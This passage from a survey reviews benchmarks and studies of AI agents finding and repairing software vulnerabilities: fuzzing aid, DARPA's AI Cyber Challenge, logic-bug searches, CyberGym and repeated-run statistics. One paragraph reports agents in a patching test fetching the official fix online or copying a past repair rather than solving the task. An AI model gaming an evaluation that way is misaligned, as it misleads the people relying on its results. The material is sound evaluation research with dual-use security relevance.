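Feedback raised the average success rate from 19.3 to 36.4 per cent. With it, agents reached the right function in 75.2 per cent of attempts, up from 62.6, and satisfied the branch condition in 48.4 per cent of those, up from 30.8. Without it, some agents stopped at a near miss because they could not tell that the attempt had failed.

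With feedback from the checker, the three models that did worst without it solved 13 to 16 more tasks, while Qwen3.8-Max, which did best without it, solved 3 more. Qwen3.8-Max may have been able to work out from the source code much of what the others learned from the checker. The tasks it still failed may also have been the hardest. Shi and colleagues made only one attempt per task and tested no model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so the pattern may not hold for those companies' models.

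How much the feedback helped depended on the agent around the model. In the bare Terminus-2 scaffold, the average success rate rose only from 3.2 to 7.2 per cent with feedback. Given feedback, Kimi-K2.6 succeeded in 35 per cent of tasks in Claude Code, 16.7 per cent in its maker's own Kimi Code and 3.7 per cent in Terminus-2. It succeeded less often in Terminus-2 than in Kimi Code even though it typically used the checker more, about 25 times per task compared with 4.

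Higher reasoning effort, which lets the model think for longer, may also help. GLM-5.1 solved 15 tasks with feedback at low effort, 17 at medium and 23 at high. Without feedback it solved 4, 2 and 11. With one attempt per task, gaps of this size could partly be luck.

In a third test, agents had 12 hours per program to reach any code that a fuzzer had not reached in 72 hours. Five models found 13 distinct bugs in six of the 11 programs, but the researchers did not check how many a fuzzer would have found in another 12 hours.

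Frontier models also do well when they can test their inputs. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (Sheng, Kezic and colleagues, 2026) gave three Claude models 77 tasks from 43 open-source projects, each with a test harness and a sanitizer. The models could submit inputs but could not run a fuzzer on the harness. Claude Opus 4.8 triggered a crash in 60 of the 77 tasks (78 per cent). That is far above its 12.6 per cent recall in Semgrep's test, but the two figures measure different things. In FuzzingBrain-Bench, every target contained a known crash, the harness showed where to attack, and any crash counted as a success.

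### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest organised test of models combined with fuzzers was the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in real C and Java projects, most of them modelled on past flaws but newly written so that models could not have memorised them.

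According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven teams' systems together found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86 per cent) and repaired 43 (68 per cent). DARPA first gave the number of planted flaws as 70, which made the share found 77 per cent, and later corrected it. In the semifinal a year earlier, the shares found and repaired were 37 and 25 per cent. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and the average cost was about $152 per task. Because the 86 per cent combines the results of all seven systems, it overstates what any one of them could do.

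In *SoK*, a later study of the final, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested what fuzzing alone would have found. They ran ordinary fuzzers three times for up to six hours on each harness that led to a planted flaw.

| | C | Java | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 40 | 23 | 63 |
| Found by fuzzing alone | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Found only by the teams' systems | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Found by neither | 2 | 5 | 7 |

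Zhang and colleagues credit the models with most of the 22 additional flaws. Three of the teams had little more than ordinary fuzzers plus a model, and each still found several flaws that fuzzing had missed. To reach many of these flaws, an input had to meet a format or condition that random changes seldom satisfy, such as a valid PDF with an embedded form, a compressed block or a text pattern. The models read the rules in the source code and wrote short Python scripts to generate suitable inputs. Most teams then passed these inputs to the fuzzers, which could vary even a failed attempt until it caused a crash.

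Of the 22 flaws, 15 were in tasks that gave the system a recent code change to examine, which was a strong hint about where to look. The systems also started with working test harnesses, and the organisers did not score five projects that had none.

The ranking depended as much on reliable engineering as on skill at finding flaws. Compiling one project, Wireshark, took about a terabyte of disk space and probably crashed two of the leading systems. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, against 219.4 for the runner-up, largely because its system kept working throughout. Zhang and colleagues estimate that ordinary fuzzing and a simple repair agent would have reached the top three if they had run reliably.

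### Flaws that do not crash

Almost all this evidence concerns flaws that cause a detectable failure when triggered. A sanitizer stops a program when it makes an illegal memory access, whatever the program is for, so one detector works on every C project. The missing ownership check in the medical-records service causes no such failure for fuzzers or symbolic execution to detect.

Some flaws lie in between, because a tester can build a signal for them. A detector for path traversal, for example, can watch for a program that opens a file outside its permitted folder. *ToFu* (2026) describes a fuzzer for servers that provide tools to language models, in which a model picks suitable detectors for each tool. With only the eleven always-on detectors running, path traversal, server-side request forgery and command injection almost disappeared from the results. With every detector running on every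 tool, over 90 per cent of the reports on tools that no other version flagged were false, because opening a file or fetching an address is a flaw in some tools but the purpose of others.

An agent can also write the tests that reveal bugs. In property-based testing, a programmer states a rule that should hold for every valid input, and a tool generates inputs until one breaks it. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, gave the programmer's role to Claude Code. Their agent reads a function's name, documentation and callers, proposes a rule and writes the test. If the test fails, the agent considers whether the code or the rule is wrong before it reports a bug. In the numerical library NumPy, it proposed that a certain statistical distribution should yield only positive numbers, and its test found negative ones.

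An agent using Claude Opus 4.1 examined more than 100 Python packages and filed 984 reports of bugs of all kinds, not just security flaws. The researchers checked 50 reports and judged 28 valid, 16 of them worth reporting to a maintainer. When the model ranked all the reports, 86 per cent of the top-ranked ones were valid.

The remaining errors show that a signal the agent infers from the code can be wrong. In a date library, the agent tested the rule that Easter falls on a Sunday and found years in which the function returned another day. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function used the older Julian calendar.

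## Does it help to tell the agent what the code should do?

Telling an agent which rule the code breaks helps a lot. In an Anthropic experiment on 21 known bugs that cause no crash, the best method found 11 from the source code alone. When the researchers supplied the broken rule, one method found 20 and another found all 21. But an auditor rarely knows in advance which rule a program breaks. Information that can be written down beforehand, such as how a project works or what its users are allowed to do, probably helps less, and researchers have seldom measured its effect.

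### A wrong answer without a crash

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as behaviour that conflicts with a program's invariants. This invented compressor has one. It replaces each run of identical bytes with the length of the run and the byte itself:

```python
def compress(data):
    packed, i = [], 0
    while i < len(data):
        run = 1
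        while i + run < len(data) and data[i + run] == data[i]:
            run += 1
        packed += [run % 256, data[i]]
        i += run
    return bytes(packed)

def decompress(packed):
    data = b""
    for run, value in zip(packed[::2], packed[1::2]):
        data += bytes([value]) * run
    return data
```

A byte can hold numbers only up to 255, so the program stores the remainder after dividing the length by 256. For a run of 300 zeros it stores 44, and `decompress` returns 44 zeros. Neither function crashes or accesses memory it shouldn't. The output is wrong only because decompressing must return the original data, an invariant that appears nowhere in the code.

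Detecting a logic bug, unlike detecting a crash, requires knowing what the program should do, and developers often leave those rules unwritten. In *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (2001), Engler, Chen and colleagues called this a major obstacle to finding errors. They inferred the rules from the code itself and looked for contradictions. If nearly every caller of a function checks for an error and one does not, that caller may have a bug. A language model can also use names, comments and documentation to infer the rules, but it can infer the wrong one, as the agent that tested the date of Easter did.

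Many security flaws are silent in this way. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026) describes NOVA, a system from the security company Palo Alto Networks that reported 14,090 vulnerabilities in 3,915 open-source projects. Only 8 per cent were memory, calculation or resource flaws, the kinds that fuzzers usually find. Most of the rest involved problems such as broken access control, injection and path traversal. The company has not named any affected project, so outsiders cannot check the count, and the mix of flaws depends on which projects it scanned.

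### Four ways to look for 21 bugs

Anthropic's researchers collected 21 logic bugs that became public between 2016 and 2026. Nine were in the database SQLite, eight in the image library image-png, and four in compression libraries (three in zstd and one in Brotli). According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, the model received the unrepaired source code but not the repair. It had three runs per bug with each method and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. A bug counted as found if any submitted input made the repaired and unrepaired programs return different results. The grader compared the results only after a run ended, so the model could not use the repaired program as a guide.

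The experiment compared four methods. The compressor above shows how each kind of search generally works:

- **Agentic code review.** The agent reads the code, notices the remainder and asks what happens to a run longer than 255. It then writes an input to test its suspicion.
- **Informal correctness proof.** The model argues in ordinary language that the code always obeys the rule. The argument needs the stored length to equal the real length, and that step fails at 256.
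- **Model-assisted fuzzing.** The model helps to set up a fuzzer, for example with a test that compresses and decompresses each generated input and compares the result with the original. Random data hardly ever contains 256 identical bytes in a row, so the fuzzer may run for a long time without finding the bug.
- **Model-driven symbolic execution.** The model turns the rule into a condition, and a solver looks for a length that breaks it. On this tiny program it would find 256 at once.

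All these runs used Claude Mythos 5. The researchers gave the model the invariant in the informed trials, but it had to work out the invariant itself in the blind trials.

| Method | Blind: bugs found | Informed: bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Model-assisted fuzzing | 0 | 1 |
| Model-driven symbolic execution | 0 | 13 by reading the code, 2 of them confirmed by the engine |

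The two methods that rely on reading and reasoning did far better than the others, which is why Anthropic concluded that the simplest methods worked best. The gap between those two is too small to rank them. Fuzzing and symbolic execution are at a particular disadvantage in the blind setting because both need a correct rule to recognise a wrong answer. Even with the rule, the symbolic engine confirmed only two of the 13 bugs the model had already found by reading. SAILOR, described earlier, got much more from symbolic execution, but it looked for memory errors and ran the engine on one function at a time.

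It is more surprising that fuzzing succeeded only once, because checking a stated rule on generated inputs is close to property-based testing. Anthropic had earlier judged property-based testing suitable for many security-relevant logic bugs, and an agent using it found real bugs in Python libraries. One likely reason is that SQLite and the compression libraries are among the most heavily tested programs, so violations that random inputs reach easily were probably fixed long ago.

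### Is the hypothesis the bottleneck?

When given the invariant, the model found nearly every bug by review or proof. It could therefore locate the faulty code, understand it and construct an input that exposed it. In the blind trials, it most often failed earlier, at working out which rule the code might break and where. Anthropic's researchers also say that forming such a hypothesis from source code alone remains a challenge.

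The supplied rule defines correct behaviour, but it also points the agent to a part of the program. SQLite must satisfy thousands of rules, so being told one of them greatly shortens the search. How much the rule reveals depends on its wording. Any auditor could write "Decompressing must return the original data" for any compressor, whereas "Runs longer than 255 bytes must keep their length" nearly describes the bug.

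The code also broke every rule used in the informed trials. An auditor who listed a library's rules and checked each in turn would mostly be checking rules the code follows. If a library broke one of its 200 rules, an agent that wrongly reported violations of 5 per cent of the others would produce about ten false reports alongside the real one. The 20 and 21 are therefore closer to an upper limit than to a forecast of what such an audit would find.

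The blind scores may also be too low because they don't count other bugs the model found. During the runs, it found 316 distinct bugs besides the 21, all in older versions of the projects. A model verified the findings and merged duplicates. Developers had already fixed or knew about 189 of these bugs, and Anthropic was reporting the other 127.

### Newer models and their memory

The researchers repeated the blind code review with nine models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Newer models are evidently much better at forming the hypothesis themselves, unless they have memorized the bugs.

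To test whether the models remembered the bugs, the researchers asked each one about all 21 without showing it any code. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 recalled none. Sonnet 5 claimed to recall three, but it claimed to recall invented bugs about as often. Opus 5 and later models recalled eight to ten of the ten bugs from 2024 or earlier, and at most one of the 11 newer ones. So the best models already knew about almost half of the bugs in the test.

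Nine of the bugs were unfamiliar to every model, and on these the trend is still upwards.

| Model | Bugs that no model recognised | Other bugs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 12 | 1 of 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 of 9 | 4 of 12 | 5 of 21 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 5 of 9 | 10 of 12 | 15 of 21 |

Mythos 5.2 did better on the bugs that some model recognised, as one would expect if memory helped, but so did Opus 4.5, which recalled none of them. Those bugs may be easier, perhaps because bugs that people write about are often simple to explain. Memory probably raised the newest model's score a little, so five out of nine is the safer estimate of its ability, though nine bugs is a very small sample. A model may also remember something about a bug that it cannot name when asked.

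### Programs whose rules are public

The researchers also searched current software for unknown bugs. Agentic code review found a flaw in Caliptra, a design for the part of a chip that checks whether software is genuine. The flaw could have let the chip run unverified firmware. The review also found a macOS flaw that could let a local user take ownership of certain files and gain full control of the computer. Both flaws had fixes by the time Anthropic published.

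Informal correctness proofs exposed more than 100 bugs in the Linux eBPF verifier and several dozen in the Rust compiler. The verifier decides whether a small program may run inside the Linux kernel, and the compiler is supposed to reject ordinary Rust code that could misuse memory. In one case, the compiler accepted code that read memory the program had already released.

Both of these programs are built to enforce a well-known rule. The model did not have to infer that unsafe programs must fail the check, so this kind of search resembles the informed trials more than the blind ones. The same may be true of other software with a clear central guarantee, such as a compressor, a password checker or a payment ledger. A large business application, by contrast, has hundreds of smaller rules about who may do what, and its developers may never have written most of them down.

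### How scores rise with information

Two benchmarks from 2025 vary how much the agent learns about a flaw. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, collected 1,507 memory flaws from 188 projects that Google's fuzzing service had tested. The agent must produce a proof of concept, with information at one of four levels:

- Level 0: the source code only.
- Level 1: the code and a description of the flaw, typically about 24 words long. This is the main test.
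- Level 2: also the record of function calls at the moment of the crash.
- Level 3: also the repair and the repaired code.

A description of two dozen words raised GPT-4.1's success rate in OpenHands from 3.5 per cent of tasks at level 0 to about 9.4 per cent at level 1. The extra information at levels 2 and 3 raised it much further. Similarly, the agents in VulnGym seemed to gain more from a plain-English advisory than from an exact line of code.

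GPT-4.1's scores are now out of date. The original study's best result was 22.0 per cent, from GPT-5 on 300 of the tasks. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology website, lists Anthropic's score of 83.1 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview, measured on all 1,507 tasks with one attempt each. The site warns that published scores come from different subsets and set-ups. A high score on the main test is also weak evidence of how often a model would notice a flaw without being given the description.

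A successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), measures that difference with newer models. It uses 920 flaws from 139 projects in two kinds of task. In one, the agent receives the crash record and an input that triggers the flaw, and has to repair the code. In the other, it receives only the code and a way to build it, and must find a flaw, trigger it and repair it. Each run was limited to $10 and 90 minutes. The last column counts only runs in which the agent's repair also stopped the crash caused by the flaw on the researchers' list.

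| Model | Repaired, given the crash | Found and repaired any flaw, given only the code | Found and repaired the listed flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (first 615 tasks) | 82.3% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no spending limit | 85.8% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

All of these models could repair a flaw they had been shown, and they differed mainly in how well they found one. Some of the gap comes from the budget, since Opus 4.6 rose from 37.9 to 62.6 per cent when it could spend freely. An agent can evidently make up for part of the missing information by searching longer. Even so, no model found the listed flaw much more than a quarter of the time, so an auditor who needs one particular flaw repaired would usually not get it.

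Memory seems to matter less here than in the logic-bug experiment. Without a spending limit, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 34.2 per cent of tasks whose flaws became public before its training cutoff and 34.8 per cent of those whose flaws became public later. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 21.7 and 13.0 per cent, but there were few later flaws, so the difference could be chance. Both models are older than the ones that recalled nearly all of Anthropic's older bugs, so these results don't settle how much memory matters for those newer models.

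Zhang, Ji and colleagues, in *BountyBench*, ran a similar test on flaws for which companies had paid a reward, 40 of them in 25 systems. Many do not crash anything. One is in Lunary, a platform for AI developers, where any user could delete another organisation's project because the code never checked who owned it. The agent learns about such a flaw in four steps:

1. It hears nothing about the flaw.
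2. It learns the class: "authorization bypass through user-controlled key".
3. It also sees the report's title, which reveals that the flaw lets someone delete any organisation's project.
4. It receives the whole report, and has to carry out the attack.

Scores rose as the agents were given more information. At the first step, no agent found more than 5 per cent of the flaws (two out of 40) in up to three attempts. With the whole report, the best agent successfully attacked 67.5 per cent. That agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, so the size of the gap is out of date.

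It is hard to build a detector for a missing ownership check, as the grading of these tasks shows. Zhang and colleagues had written general checks for each system, such as whether the server still responds and the data is intact, but they acknowledge that these would not have caught the Lunary flaw on its own. The grader instead ran the agent's attack on the flawed and repaired versions, as Anthropic's grader did. This method works only for flaws that somebody has already repaired.

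### Hints and reusable knowledge

The largest gains in the experiments above came from information that nobody could have written before the flaw was known. This included a description of the flaw, the record of a crash and the one invariant that the code breaks. The other kind is information that somebody could have written without knowing about the flaw, such as the rule "Users may see only their own records", a project's threat model, its build instructions or an explanation of how its login system works.

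An auditor can sometimes turn a hint such as "this project contains a missing ownership check" into something reusable by asking about ownership checks in every project, then about path traversal, then about each remaining class of flaw, as Semgrep did with its six prompts. This requires one search per class, and many of those searches will look for flaws that the project doesn't have.

Tests can also leak hints by accident. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) describes experiments at Northwestern University in which coding agents repaired 112 known security bugs. An agent with web access fetched the official repair within its first four commands. Another searched the project's history and copied an earlier, related repair almost line for line. In the same experiments, telling agents how to build and test the code raised their success on C and C++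 bugs by 20 percentage points. A team could write those instructions once and reuse them for every later bug. This gain was in repair, so the gain for detection could be smaller.

The evidence on detection is mixed. Conduit's project documents were little help to any model, and SecProbe's agents often overlooked rules in their specification. A rule in a long document may help far less than the same rule on its own. Procedures for specialised fields helped more, both in smart contracts and, after a model rewrote them, in the Linux kernel.

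A general question is easy to reuse, and it may work better than background facts. Vagabond Research's *The Bug That Shipped* had five leading models write code for ten common situations and then review it, over 3,000 trials. In an ordinary review, they caught the most serious problem 13 per cent of the time. When asked what could break once the code was in use, they caught it every time. These problems were failures under heavy load, not security flaws, and the code was short. Some of the questions were close to hints. For a program that retries failed requests, the question was what would happen if 1,000 clients did so at once, which is the problem the models had missed. An auditor could reuse a question like that only by asking it of every program that handles requests.

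Developers can also write down the rules themselves. Category's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* gives an example from a company that builds blockchain software. The rule is that any transaction the network accepts must be able to pay at least its fees when it runs. If a sender's balance is too low at that point, the whole chain can halt. The rule takes one sentence and applies to every future version of the code. Proving it in a form a computer can check took four person-weeks in July 2025, and the company expects that current agents could cut this to less than one.

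Unlike these formal proofs, the informal ones in Anthropic's experiment can contain mistakes that the model doesn't notice. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in their compiled form, and in the process found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. But a proof covers only the property that somebody chose to state. A proof that the medical-records service never crashes would not protect against a patient who changes 1041 to 1042.

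## Do repeated runs and several models find more?

Using repeated runs or several models finds more flaws, though the first few extra runs add the most. When Galea Curmi and Wilde ran 24 models twice each on the same program, a model's average run found between 68 and 91 per cent of the flaws it found in both runs combined, and no model's two runs found much more than 60 per cent of the flaws that all the models found together. Some flaws never turn up however often the same agent searches, and every run adds false reports that someone must check.

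### Why the same request gives different answers

A language model writes one token at a time, normally picking each at random according to the probabilities it gives the possible next tokens. Two runs of the same agent may therefore start with different text searches and go on to read different files. This is probably part of why Semgrep's three identical scans reported 3, 6 and 11 flaws. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), no model gave consistent results over three identical runs, although Gemini came close.

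Results vary between runs even when the search is fixed. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes BUGSTONE-E2E, a scanner that turns past CVEs into rules, lists every place in a program that matches a rule, and has a model judge each one. The researchers scanned Pillow, a Python image library, ten times with GPT-5 mini. The model received the same 8,115 places in the same batches every time, so only its verdicts could differ.

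Each of the ten scans reported between 125 and 147 places as flawed. Together they reported 243 different places, of which 56 appeared in all ten scans and 55 in only one. The model gave the same verdict every time for 93 per cent of the places it checked. Nearly all the variation came from about 500 borderline cases.

A single recall figure doesn't show whether repeated runs would find more flaws. An agent with a recall of 50 per cent might find each flaw in half of its runs, or it might find the same half of the flaws every time. Running it again helps a lot in the first case and not at all in the second. Consistent results are also not necessarily accurate, since a static analyser gives the same warnings each time it scans the same code, whether or not they are right.

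### Two runs each of 24 models

Galea Curmi and Wilde ran their 24 models on Conduit with DeepSec and its engineered prompt. The 48 runs found 265 distinct security flaws. The table shows half of the models.

| Model | Flaws in each run | Overlap (Jaccard) | False-report rate | Cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 127, 115 | 0.51 | 15.0% | $0.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 105, 106 | 0.62 | 10.6% | $0.11 |
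| Qwen 3.8 (27B) | 108, 84 | 0.48 | 8.8% | $0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 101, 89 | 0.58 | 5.9% | $0.87 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 77, 110 | 0.45 | 16.8% | $0.05 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91, 82 | 0.56 | 6.5% | $1.25 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67, 86 | 0.46 | 15.8% | $1.34 |
| Minimax-M3 | 68, 71 | 0.49 | 34.5% | $0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35, 64 | 0.46 | 12.0% | $1.17 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 52, 41 | 0.48 | 12.8% | $2.90 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 19, 23 | 0.83 | 20.8% | $0.01 |
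| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 13, 10 | 0.35 | 34.0% | $0.39 |

Price was a poor guide to how many flaws a model found. GPT-5.6 Luna found more flaws than GPT-5.5 at less than a tenth of the cost per flaw, and it found the most flaws rated critical or high of any model. GLM-5.3-Flash found nearly as many flaws as GPT-5.6 Sol for a small fraction of the price. As in the prompt experiment, the costs mix actual charges with estimates, and the models ran in different agents. The costs also exclude the work of confirming each flaw. Effort settings differed too, and Opus 4.8's jump from 35 to 64 coincided with a change from high to maximum effort.

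The overlap column uses the Jaccard index:

Jaccard index = flaws found in both runs ÷ flaws found in at least one run

GPT-5.5 found 91 flaws in one run and 82 in the other, with 62 in common. Together the two runs found 91 + 82 − 62 = 111 distinct flaws, so their Jaccard index is 62/111, or 0.56. On average, each run found 86.5 of the 111 flaws, or 78 per cent. With two runs, this share always equals (1 + Jaccard index) ÷ 2, so the index range of 0.35 to 0.83 is equivalent to the 68 to 91 per cent above.

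The two models at the ends of that range also found the fewest flaws. Gemma's runs agreed with each other most, but together they found only 23 flaws, presumably some of the easiest.

GLM-5.3's two runs together found 160 of the 265 flaws (60.4 per cent), the most of any model. Another 38 flaws (14.3 per cent) were each found by only one model. Galea Curmi and Wilde conclude that complete coverage requires a combination of models. Their data support this only in part, because they compare two runs of one model with 48 runs of many models, and more runs of GLM-5.3 would also have found more flaws.

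A method that ecologists use to count animals gives a rough estimate of how many more flaws the model could find. GLM-5.3's first run found 82 of the 115 flaws that its second run found, or 71 per cent. If the first run's 127 flaws were also 71 per cent of everything the model could find, the total would be about 178. The true number is probably higher, since the method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. It is unknown how close GLM-5.3 could get to 265.

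The 38 flaws average fewer than two per model, so leaving out any one of the 24 models would usually mean missing few flaws. The researchers confirmed another 65 defects, including both ordinary bugs and security flaws, that none of the 48 runs reported.

### The arithmetic of repeated runs

If one run finds a particular flaw with probability p, it misses the flaw with probability 1 − p. The chance that n independent runs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so:

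Chance that at least one run finds the flaw = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Runs | p = 0.01 | p = 0.08 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 8% | 50% |
| 3 | 3% | 22% | 88% |
| 5 | 5% | 34% | 97% |
| 10 | 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 18% | 81% | over 99.9% |

The two lower probabilities come from an experiment with OpenAI's o3, which newer models have long since overtaken. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, the security researcher Sean Heelan (2025) tested it on a use-after-free that he had found by hand in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. He gave the model no tools, only a prompt with about 3,300 lines of relevant code, a short explanation of ksmbd and a request to look for use-after-free flaws.

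In Heelan's test, o3 found the flaw in 8 of 100 runs. Heelan also counted 66 runs that reported no bug and 28 false reports, but the three figures add up to 102, so one of them may be slightly off. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs and Sonnet 3.5 in none. With a longer prompt of about 12,000 lines, o3 found it in 1 of 100 runs. At o3's rates, a team would need 36 runs with the shorter prompt and 299 with the longer one for a 95 per cent chance of finding the flaw.

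In the reports from the 100 runs on the longer prompt, Heelan still noticed a similar use-after-free that he had not known about, in the code that handles logging off. It was assigned CVE-2025-37899.

### Why real runs gain less

The formula works for one flaw with a known p, but it overstates the gain from repeated runs when p is an average over many flaws, because some are much easier to find than others. Suppose an agent has a 90 per cent chance of finding each of 50 flaws and a 10 per cent chance of finding each of another 50. With the average rate of 50 per cent, the formula predicts that five runs will find 97 of the 100. They will actually find about 70, nearly all of the easy ones and 41 per cent of the hard ones. Runs of the same agent share a model, a prompt and a scaffold, so they tend to miss the same flaws.

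Repeated runs can add far fewer flaws than they would if each run were independent. In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), an agent tried to reproduce 100 known Linux kernel flaws and succeeded on 56 in one run and 52 in another. If the runs had been independent, with the same chance of success on every flaw, together they would have reproduced about 79, but they reproduced 63. A third attempt at the remaining flaws added one, and further attempts added none. The agent was reproducing known flaws, not searching for new ones, but the Pillow scans also show diminishing returns. On average, three scans found 76 per cent of what all ten found, and five found 86 per cent.

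Repeating a scan cannot find a flaw if the model is never asked to judge the flawed code. Pillow's maintainers later disclosed and repaired 21 vulnerabilities that were present in the version BUGSTONE-E2E scanned. Only five of these were passed to the model to judge. A typical scan reported one of the five, and the ten scans together reported four. The other 16 never reached the model, mostly because no rule picked out the code.

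An extra run can find more if it searches somewhere new. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes a scanner that began as a written security procedure for a single repository. One run then found about half of the bugs that several runs found, mostly the simpler ones. The current scanner keeps a grid of code areas and types of attack, and it creates tasks for the combinations it has barely examined. Each additional pass costs roughly half as much as the initial search. Cloudflare says that repeated runs still find new bugs, but it does not say how many the scanner misses.

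### A second model or a second run

Researchers have to hold the number of attempts fixed to separate the benefit of using different models from that of making more attempts. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) did this with 95 CVEs that AISLE's system had discovered. Ten cheap models examined the vulnerable files four times each. An automatic judge gave credit only if a report had the right location, cause, attack conditions and impact.

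On average, one pass found 68 per cent of the CVEs that the same model found in four passes. GPT-5.6 Luna, the best model, found 65 CVEs in its four passes. One pass from each of the four best models found 68 CVEs, only three more. Twelve passes by three inexpensive models found 70 CVEs for $66, about half the $128 that Luna's four passes cost.

In one of the test's two versions, the models also received a generated briefing on the code, and all forty passes together found 84 CVEs. Nine of the 11 CVEs that every model missed were in C programs. These figures are probably too optimistic for ordinary code, because an AI system had already found every flaw in the set. AISLE also built the benchmark.

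*Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection*, another AISLE study, reports a much bigger saving. Running the strongest model repeatedly until it had at least an 80 per cent chance of finding 45 of 50 CVEs cost $41, while a mixture of cheap models reached the same target for under $1. But the researchers had chosen flaws that models find on some runs and miss on others, and extra attempts help most with such flaws.

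Mixing models helped less in the Pillow scans. One GPT-5 mini scan flagged 78 per cent of the places that GPT-5.5 flagged, about the same as the 79 per cent overlap between two GPT-5 mini scans. Switching models therefore changed the results about as much as rerunning the same model, perhaps because the scanner's rules had already limited which code both models checked. GPT-5 mini cost about $161 per scan and GPT-5.5 about $900, so a team could have run GPT-5 mini five times for less than one GPT-5.5 scan. Nobody confirmed the flaws by running the code, so the overlap shows only that the models agreed.

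Changing the scaffold may add more than changing the model. The BUGSTONE-E2E scanner was also tested on an old version of the cryptography library wolfSSL that contained 64 flaws its maintainers later published. It found 33 with GPT-5 mini, and adding the results from Kimi-K2.5 raised the total to 35. Scaffolds from OpenAI, Anthropic and Visa together found eight more, and no system found the other 21. Those scaffolds also used different models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the scaffolds.

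### Systems that combine models

Microsoft has published the most scores for a system of this kind. Its *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes MDASH, which runs more than 100 specialised agents on several models. Some agents propose flaws, others argue for and against each proposal, and a final group tries to trigger the flaw. MDASH treats a flaw proposed by one model as more credible if another model fails to refute it.

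MDASH found all 21 flaws planted in an unpublished practice driver, with no false reports. It also rediscovered 96 per cent of 28 past flaws in one Windows component and all seven in another. Microsoft attributes part of the 96 per cent to a tool its engineers wrote for that component.

On CyberGym's main test, which describes each flaw to the agent, the score depends heavily on the scoring rule. In August, Suleyman and Gallot (2026), in *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH*, announced a version in which a cheap Microsoft model handles up to 90 per cent of the work and GPT-5.4 handles the rest, at half the cost of the previous combination. It scored:

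- 96 per cent if any crash counts;
- 90.4 per cent if at least one submitted input must trigger the known flaw;
- 86.3 per cent if the agent must choose a single input to submit.

The announcement compared the 96 per cent with scores of 83 to 86 per cent for four other models. Suleyman and Gallot do not say which rule produced those scores, so MDASH's lead over the best of the four could be between almost nothing and about 10 points.

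Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of changing the model. MDASH had failed on 52 of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks. With newer OpenAI models searching for the flaws and Claude Opus 4.6 still writing the inputs, it solved 19 of them. Replacing Opus with GPT-5.5 raised the number to 21, and a version of GPT-5.5 specialised for security solved 23. Microsoft does not report a retry of the 52 tasks with the original models. In *Patch-to-PoC*, a second run reproduced 7 of the 44 flaws that the first had not. At that rate, a retry would have solved about eight of Microsoft's 52 tasks, so the newer models probably account for some of the gain, but not all of it.

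Models can also alternate within a single run. The security company XBOW calls this an "alloy" and recommends it for long tasks that need several different ideas. This costs more because each model has to process and store the long prompt separately.

### More runs, more reports to check

Doubtful reports recur less often than real flaws, so extra runs add them faster. In Snyk's JavaScript test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium effort reported 36 distinct flaws from the analyser's list over five runs. Because 29 of them appeared in every run, the four runs after the first added at most seven. The model also made 60 distinct reports that were not on the list, 37 of which appeared only once. An average run contained only 20 to 27 of the 60, so the four extra runs added more than 30. Some of the unlisted reports were probably real, since the analyser misses flaws too.

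The amount of checking needed depends on the model. On Conduit, the false-report rates imply about six false reports per run for GPT-5.5 and about 37 for Minimax-M3. In Heelan's experiment, the 36 runs needed for a 95 per cent chance of success would have produced about three correct reports and ten false ones. With the longer prompt, he estimated one useful report for every 50 or so. Heelan argues that even a huge share of nonsense is tolerable if an automatic check can filter it out, which is easier for memory flaws than for missing ownership checks.

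A team that keeps only the reports that recur across runs may still keep false ones. In one of Snyk's test programs, all 25 runs of the Claude models reported an SQL injection in a function that printed the query without sending it to a database. In another, all 25 runs reported an injection that Snyk's analyser had missed and that Snyk thinks is probably real.

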